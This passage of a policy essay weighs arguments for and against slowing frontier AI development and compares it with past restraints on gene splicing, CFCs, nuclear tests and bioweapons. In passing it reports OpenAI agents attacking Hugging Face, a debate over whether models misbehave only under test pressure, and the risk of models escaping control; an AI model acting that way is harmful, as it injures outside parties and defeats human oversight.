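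*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument on the gap between inventing a technology and using it widely. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" too. An O'Reilly article cites Sam Altman's figures as evidence of slow adoption. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of its paying users were using such models on a given day. Anthropic's revenue growth suggests that adoption has sped up since then.

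Narayanan and Kapoor would use the time to build resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, such as better-protected hospital computers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that trying to keep dangerous AI out of most hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Downes, a blogger on education and technology, quotes their three objections to "extraordinary interventions": they restrict activity because of anticipated harm, limit the freedom of people not directly responsible for any harm, and bypass normal government. A pause on training would do the first two, but it would not have to bypass normal government if Congress passed it as an ordinary law.

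Slow adoption offers little protection against a model that does harm before anyone outside the company uses it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference on 9 July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, that he was not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. But he said his framework was correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity", which is what many supporters of a slowdown fear. Resilience also takes time to build, and he and Kapoor concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Someone could reasonably want both the defences and a slowdown that leaves time to build them.

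Not everyone who thinks AI is an abnormal technology wants to slow it, though. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's gradual early effects do not prove that it will keep resembling past inventions. It concludes that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their weapons.

The journalist Derek Thompson praised the 2025 essay as one of the wisest pieces he had read about AI, then asked, "But what if it's wrong?" Suppose a slowdown would do society 1 unit of harm if AI is a normal technology and prevent 20 units of harm if AI would otherwise run out of control. The slowdown is worthwhile if the chance that AI would run out of control is above about 5 percent. Two people with the same values should therefore disagree about the slowdown if one puts that chance at 1 percent and the other at 10 percent.

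Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate such a probability well enough to base policy on it. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research produces superintelligence within a few years.

### Whether delay would make AI safer

Many safety researchers work by finding faults in a model, fixing them and checking whether the fixes work. Critics of a pause argued in 2023 that it would break this cycle by leaving researchers with nothing better than GPT-4 to work on. They pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and produced theories that, in the critics' view, did little to make later models safer.

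Amodei agrees that a slowdown in 2023 would have been of little use, comparing it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the danger.

The objection is much weaker against a speed limit than against a halt, because researchers would still get more capable models, only later. During a halt they could keep studying existing models, but what they learned might not apply to more advanced ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, nevertheless wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks the world is more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to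 halt AI and resume later from a worse position.

A halt could make the situation worse because computers and training methods would improve while developers waited. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, developers could buy 2.3 times as much compute for the same money after a three-year halt to large training runs. If researchers also made training three times as efficient each year, a 27-fold gain over the three years, the same money would buy about 62 times as much effective compute. If the halt also stopped most of that research, and efficiency rose only 1.3-fold a year, the total gain would be about fivefold. If a government suddenly ended a halt that had let research continue, capability could jump sharply without anyone having been able to study it in stages.

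Without the halt, however, AI would have reached the same level sooner. The added danger comes from how suddenly AI would advance, which a government could reduce by raising the limit gradually. If it let developers double their effective compute every three months, they would need about 18 months to close a 62-fold gap. Companies would lobby to go faster, so the schedule would be safer if the law set it in advance.

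Limits could also move research to people regulators can't see. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) records a conversation between a supporter of a pause and antra, a contributor to Anima Labs who opposes one. antra points out that small groups have little reason to look for better training methods now, because investors expect the big companies to find them first. Stopping those companies would make secret research more profitable. AI is also useful to an owner who hides it, unlike a weapon meant to deter, which works only if others know about it. antra thinks limits on training would last three or four years at most before somebody broke them. The supporter came away more wary of a pause but still favoured a carefully planned slowdown.

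Secret developers would probably progress slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that a tenth of the compute gives about a third of the research speed, which implies that a group with a hundredth would go about a ninth as fast. It would need four and a half years to make six months of normal progress. A temporary slowdown therefore looks more practical than a permanent ban, unless a secret group finds a method that needs far less compute. O'Callahan adds that the leading Chinese companies currently publish their models' weights, so outsiders would notice if they stopped.

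### Who would gain power

A worldwide halt would need an authority that could monitor chips and punish countries that cheated. Some opponents fear that this authority would become a permanent global tyranny, which they regard as an existential catastrophe in itself. Governments might also exempt their own armies and spies, and would then control the most capable AI.

antra's objection needs no tyrant. Rules written after a frightening accident would come from politicians who are good at exploiting fear, and they could discard a careful plan whenever it became inconvenient. Even if the chance of good rules were 50 percent, antra argues, there would be a 50 percent chance of bad ones that permanently damaged work on alignment. This is a poor bet for someone who thinks AI will probably go fairly well anyway, and a much better one for someone who expects disaster.

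Racing can concentrate power too, since the first company or country to build superintelligence might dominate everyone else. O'Callahan asks people who want to win the race whether they would count it as a victory if an AI they only hoped to control took over the world.

Some limits would require much more intrusive enforcement than others. A developer would need about a thousand H100 chips to perform 10²⁵ operations in four months, so inspectors enforcing that limit could focus on sizeable data centres. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which covers clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, they would also have to visit universities and small businesses. People who fear state power have good reason to treat these as different proposals.

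### Postponed medicines

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about AI, delaying it would mean more people die of diseases it could have cured.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 30 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8.2 billion people. On average, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.37 percentage points. Someone who expected a reduction of only 0.1 percentage points should oppose the delay, at least if they count only people alive today. Including future generations would make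 a much smaller reduction worthwhile. The delay would also lead to fewer deaths if clinical trials, which AI can't easily shorten, determined when patients got new drugs.

A slowdown could bring some of AI's benefits sooner. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving compute from making models more capable to safety research and serving customers. In their illustration, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. During that year, hospitals and laboratories could use existing models more, but they would have to wait for any discovery that required a better model.

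### The charge of self-interest

The day after he spoke in Ireland, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and called the warnings "a hoax". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes Trump asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. One answer is that leading companies sometimes want rules that would hurt their rivals more. For example, Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that let the US government regulate tobacco, and competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

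The investor David Sacks, who has shaped much of Trump's AI policy, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. He told companies that were worried about their models to slow down without asking "anyone else's permission", and suggested that they feared lawsuits over a cyberattack. That advice doesn't account for what a company loses by slowing down alone. His suggestion about lawsuits supports the warnings, because a company has little reason to fear such a lawsuit unless it thinks its models could do serious damage.

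Karpf's criticism is more serious because he accepts that Amodei means what he says. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was not worried enough to delay going public. He is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside the companies. Bank supervisors have government backing, while AI evaluators would work beside people earning around $400,000 in entry-level jobs. He predicts that an evaluator paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

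*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the best evidence that the warnings are sincere. Amodei took part in a recorded debate about the risk of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked publicly about an arms race and hired an adviser who suggested a coalition of AI companies working with an international body. Researchers with no company to protect are worried too. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, now campaigns about the danger. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he thought refusing could cost him $2 million in equity.

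This evidence makes a hoax very unlikely, but it does not answer Karpf, since a sincere person can propose rules that suit his own company. The rules themselves are a better guide to whom they favour. A licence that cost $10 million a year would take about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20 percent of the revenue of a start-up that sold $50 million of AI. A cap that applied only to the largest training runs would restrict Anthropic but not the start-up.

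People who dismiss the danger also have money at stake. Huang sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. A financial stake is a good reason to check someone's argument, but it can't show whether AI is dangerous.

Distrust of motives is also international. China called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Amodei's plan included export controls that would preserve the American lead during a slowdown, which gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion.

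### The complaint that pacing is too weak

Other critics distrust calls for pacing because they consider the proposals too weak. Mowshowitz reproduces Nate Soares's response to the July letter. Soares says experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he writes, somebody would close it immediately. He thinks security measures and oversight would be futile once AI was improving itself in earnest. He wanted the letter to call for an option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

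Mowshowitz preferred that wording but thought many people would not have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop". However, Leicht observes that as long as nobody settles what pacing means, opponents will accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters will promise benefits that might not follow.

The same dispute broke out over Amodei's November essay, in which he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. A politician who consulted both Amodei and Lifland would hear that the danger was urgent but get incompatible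 advice about whether to pause. However, Soares called the July letter progress, which suggests that the two camps can at least cooperate on preparing the tools.

### What the public thinks

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, asked 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 about the speed of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said it was too fast and 8 percent too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27 percent said it was about right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

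Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans answered "too fast." The margin of error is wider for each party than for the whole sample, so the true Republican figure could easily be 50 percent.

People can give that answer for different reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. A limit on frontier training would do little to protect his job if existing technology can already drive trucks. The question also doesn't mention a law or the possible drawbacks of a slower pace. Gallup came closer to asking about that trade-off in 2025, when it found that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. But its question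 left out China, share prices and delayed medicines.

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with countries such as China, the goal behind Trump's main argument against a slowdown.

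Public worry about AI has not led to binding limits, partly because worried voters have no obvious party to support. Only 31 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but just 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. A politician who opposes limits may therefore lose few votes to the other party.

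The parties' leaders also want different things. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hurried regulation could help China and proposed a meeting with the industry, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries demanded immediate action, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, called for a full pause on self-improving AI. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and a president who opposed a limit could veto it, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

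Opponents of strict rules are also well organised. In 2025, technology investors and executives started a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in 2026. Ordinary voters who think AI is moving too fast have no comparable organisation, and they have many other issues to consider when they vote.

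Much of the public's worry about AI has focused on data centres. Superville and Tang describe complaints from both parties about farmland, water and electricity bills. Voters can see a data centre, so a candidate can oppose one without having to explain recursive self-improvement. This opposition can delay construction in one town, but developers can build elsewhere and continue training on the computers they already have.

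### What evidence could settle

| Question | Evidence that would help | What would still depend on values |
|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous AI near? | Whether automated research keeps speeding up progress | How small a chance of disaster justifies precautions |
| Would more time make AI safer? | Whether safety methods that work on one model still work on the next | How much safety is worth a year's delay |
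| Would research move out of sight? | Better counts of chips and trials of inspection | How much monitoring is acceptable |
| How much would medicine lose? | How much sooner patients get treatments that AI helped to find | How to weigh people alive now against future generations |
| Are the companies self-interested? | Whether they support rules that would cost them more than their rivals | Whether private companies should set the pace at all |

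People can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Amodei took the Hugging Face attack as a warning that a more capable swarm of agents could cause a catastrophe. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* quotes a commenter who compares tests like OpenAI's to locking someone in a liquor store and then calling them a violent drunk. In the commenter's view, the models misbehave under artificial pressure and avoid such situations when left to themselves. Researchers could test this by giving the same models equally hard tasks with and without the pressure, and letting them choose whether to continue. If the models attacked outsiders only under pressure, the commenter's explanation would be much more plausible.

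People can disagree about a slowdown because of what antra calls "genuine value conflict", which no experiment could settle. antra sees good in a future where diverse forms of intelligent life flourish even if humans have lost power, while others find any such future unacceptable. Even if they agreed on every forecast, one side would welcome an outcome that the other wants to prevent.

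## Earlier technologies that were restrained

People have restrained technologies before without first agreeing on how dangerous they were. In the 1970s, molecular biologists disagreed about whether gene splicing could start an epidemic, but they paused the experiments that worried them most until they had written safety rules. Attempts to restrain other technologies have had mixed results.

| Technology | Who had to agree | What they gave up | First common rules | Main check | Known breaches |
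|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Molecular biologists in about 13 countries | Some experiments for seven months, then the freedom to choose their own precautions | US guidelines in 1976, two years after the call for a halt | Colleagues, then the agency that funded the work | None during the halt, two soon after |
| Cloned and gene-edited babies | Scientists and fertility clinics everywhere | Fame and a small market | National bans, many since the 1990s | Almost none before a birth | He Jiankui in 2018 |
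| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 24 countries at first, later all | A profitable product | Treaty in 1987, 13 years after the first warning | Production reports and air samples | Smugglers in the 1990s, factories in China after 2012 |
| Nuclear tests | Three countries at first | Tests above ground | Treaty in 1963, five years after talks began | Seismometers, air samples, satellites | The Soviet Union left a voluntary halt in 1961 |
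| Spread of nuclear weapons | Nearly all countries | The option of building a bomb | Treaty in 1968, in force in 1970 | International inspectors | Iraq, Libya and North Korea, among others |
| Biological weapons | Nearly all countries | A weapon few armies trusted | Treaty in 1972, in force in 1975 | None | The Soviet Union |

### Gene splicing and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack called Paul Berg at Stanford to object to an experiment. Berg's group planned to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters, and Pollack worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that Berg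 postponed the experiment because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

By 1974 scientists could put foreign genes into bacteria quite easily. That July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to suspend some of these experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume the work under strict precautions. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) writes that everyone observed the halt. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a review for a US bioethics commission, knew of no violations.

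The halt cost the scientists little money because, as the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted, the new methods had no practical application yet. They did risk losing their place in a very competitive field. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most of the research, so it could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines it issued in June 1976.

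Those guidelines matched the precautions to the danger. Simple experiments needed only good laboratory practice, while the riskiest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some work, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. By 1979 the experiments had caused no harm, and the NIH relaxed the rules that year.

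In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during the dispute, recalls about five years of angry argument after the Asilomar conference. Congress considered at least twelve bills and passed none. Fredrickson preferred guidelines because he could revise them more easily than a law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

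Scientists found it harder to hold back as the potential rewards grew. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to clone the rat insulin gene and used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan describes the breach as inadvertent at first, and the carrier turned out to be safe. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria in March, but the public learned of the breach only when a journalist reported it in September. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants.

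Cook-Deegan compares the scientists to racing drivers who will hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag. He thinks it would have been quite another matter to put "a permanent governor on the engine", meaning a device that limits its speed. Pacing would do roughly the same to AI development.

Berg doubts that a conference like Asilomar would settle later disputes. He thinks it succeeded because the scientists raised the alarm about their own work and acted before a permanent opposition had formed. He expects less from such conferences where people have money at stake or disagree about ethics.

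### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Governments failed to agree on a treaty against human cloning. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* dates the first attempts to 1997, after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Countries could not agree on whether to allow cloned embryos for research, and in 2005 the United Nations settled for a nonbinding declaration.

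Nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby. Greely (2020), in *'A real mystery'*, points out that scientists had known for nearly seven years that they could clone human embryos, and that many countries had never banned reproductive cloning. Almost everyone holds back because they have so little to gain. Few parents want a clone, and a doctor who tried to make one would probably become notorious.

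Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit, is tempting but widely prohibited. The Center for Genetics and Society's 2020 survey of 106 countries, *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to protect them from HIV. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, but none raised the alarm in public. China's rules were also weak. The main ethics guidelines had no penalties, and a clinic could be fined only about $4,300 under another set of rules (Library of Congress, 2018). A court nevertheless sent him to prison for three years for practising medicine illegally. China then made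 it a crime to implant an edited embryo, in a law dated 1 March 2021, 27 months after his announcement (NPC Observer, *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People's Republic of China*).

Companies are now testing the limits on embryo editing. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three American start-ups that planned to edit embryos. Two of them had closed by the spring, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. In September, Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reported that a founder of one of those two had started another company, Origin Genomics, which hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

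Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease, because those at risk can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples who would pass on one of 19 genetic disorders to every embryo. One biologist told a 2025 meeting that editing was therefore useful only for enhancement, such as making children smarter. If that ever worked reliably, far more parents would want it, and the bans would be much harder to maintain than they have been so far.

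### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed this for years. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but 24 countries and the European Community did not sign the Montreal Protocol until September 1987. It required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them altogether.

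The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they accounted for about 2 percent of its revenue. It also expected to sell substitutes. In 1986 it endorsed an international limit, which would bind its foreign competitors too, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed out, and MIRI's draft AI treaty has trade bans modeled on this one. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch away from CFCs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

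Cheating on the CFC ban was profitable but detectable. In the 1990s smugglers sold CFCs to Americans who needed to refill old car air conditioners. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell, but the violation had gone unnoticed for about six years.

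### Nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. No treaty required the halt, and no inspectors monitored it. It lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Two months later, the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history. The halt had not stopped anyone from preparing for the next test. AI developers could likewise use a pause to design the models they plan to train afterwards.

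The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where aircraft and distant instruments could detect them. The treaty left underground tests legal because the countries could not agree on how to verify a ban. An underground test could look like a small earthquake, and the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to tell the two apart, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out more tests after it than before. A cap on large AI training runs could have a similar weakness if developers moved their effort to smaller experiments.

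In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to build any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament negotiations. American protection has also given allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own.

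Inspectors have missed serious violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme near sites that they visited, and they learned its extent only after the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted stronger rules that let its inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that accept the rules. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

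A complete ban on nuclear tests, agreed in 1996, has never taken legal effect because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Yet North Korea was the only country that openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. Other governments had little need to test and expected political damage if they did.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped to write it and signed on the first day. Within about two years, it had set up Biopreparat to develop such weapons behind a front of civilian medical research. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. Its scientists deliberately used gene splicing to make bacteria resist antibiotics, which the scientists at Asilomar had feared might happen by accident.

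The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but did not learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

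Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the US biological weapons programme in 1969. Inspections might have reassured them. The case is also evidence against relying on employees to expose a secret AI project, since tens of thousands of people kept the Soviet programme mostly hidden for about 15 years.

### Restraint without a treaty

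Katja Grace argues that countries and companies often hold back from valuable technologies without any treaty. She lists nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human gene editing and much medical research, and concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think.

One of her examples is that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. The history broadly supports her. Some children developed rheumatic fever after receiving an experimental vaccine in the 1960s, and in 1979 the agency prohibited strep A material in bacterial vaccines. It withdrew the rule in 2005, but the rule had not blocked every trial. American researchers began testing a new vaccine on 28 adults in 1999. The rule applied only in the United States, so drug companies elsewhere could have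 gone ahead, but most of the deaths were in poor countries, where a vaccine would have earned them little.

Grace also writes that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, "without explicit coordination between those countries". This is only partly right, because the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, bans heritable editing in the 29 countries that have ratified it (Genetic Literacy Project, *Drawing a line*, 2022). But 75 countries had bans in 2020, so at least 46 of them did not belong to the convention. Most of the restraint therefore came from national decisions, as Grace suggests, though these countries could also see what others were doing.

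AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering, which would cool the planet deliberately, would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even experiments. The paper also estimates a loss of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, as well as thousands of lives, for the countries that turned away from nuclear power.

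These figures show that people sometimes forgo very large benefits, but not how often, because a list of restrained technologies leaves out the ones that nobody managed to restrain. Also, nobody is yet earning trillions from geoengineering, and a possible future profit is easier to give up than income that already pays salaries.

Much of this restraint is also local. France banned fracking in 2011, while the United States used it to become the world's largest producer of natural gas. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, while China was building more. A country that rejects fracking protects its own groundwater whatever its neighbours do. Local rules could slow AI by making it more expensive to develop, but they would protect people much less, because a country that stops developing advanced AI is still exposed to a disaster caused by AI from somewhere else.

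### How AI differs

AI is worth far more to its developers than most of these technologies were to the people who gave them up. CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, while AI models bring in nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Molecular biologists stopped before they had anything to sell. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) identifies human insulin as the first commercial health product of gene splicing, and it reached patients more than seven years after Asilomar. AI companies also have no single funder like the NIH that can cut off almost anyone who breaks the rules.

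Concealment is another difficulty because AI is useful even in secret, as antra observed, whereas a scientist cannot become famous for a baby that is kept secret. The Soviet programme suggests that governments will sometimes hide a weapon even though it cannot deter anyone while it is secret, so those drafting an AI agreement would have to expect cheating.

AI also changes much faster than diplomats negotiate. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. If AI training methods became three times as efficient every year, a compute threshold proposed at the start of those thirteen years would be about 1.6 million times too high by the end. If a violation took six years to discover, as the one in China did, the American lead could be long gone by then. Speed is less of a problem for a temporary halt, since the biologists held their conference only seven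 months after their letter.

On the other hand, AI has fewer leading developers. Hundreds of laboratories could have spliced genes in 1974, and any good fertility clinic might now edit an embryo. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable AI models, and the leaders of five of them signed the White House Accord together. A small group is easier to monitor and bring together, though each member has more power to wreck an agreement. This advantage will shrink as the cost of training a given model falls.

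Frontier AI depends on specialised chips. In this respect it is more like nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium or plutonium, than biological weapons, which a small laboratory can develop with ordinary equipment. But inspectors cannot find an illegal training run by sampling the air, as scientists did to trace CFC-11 emissions.

An AI disaster would also harm the developers themselves. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* studies cases where people gave up something valuable because of harms that would not directly affect them, but a developer who thinks AI might kill everyone also has a selfish reason to hold back. The biologists had a similar reason, since their own laboratory staff would have been the first to fall ill. This motive helps only if developers believe the danger is real. Biologists could learn more about the danger they faced by testing weakened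 bacteria in sealed rooms, but AI developers have no agreed way to test safely whether a much more capable model would escape their control.
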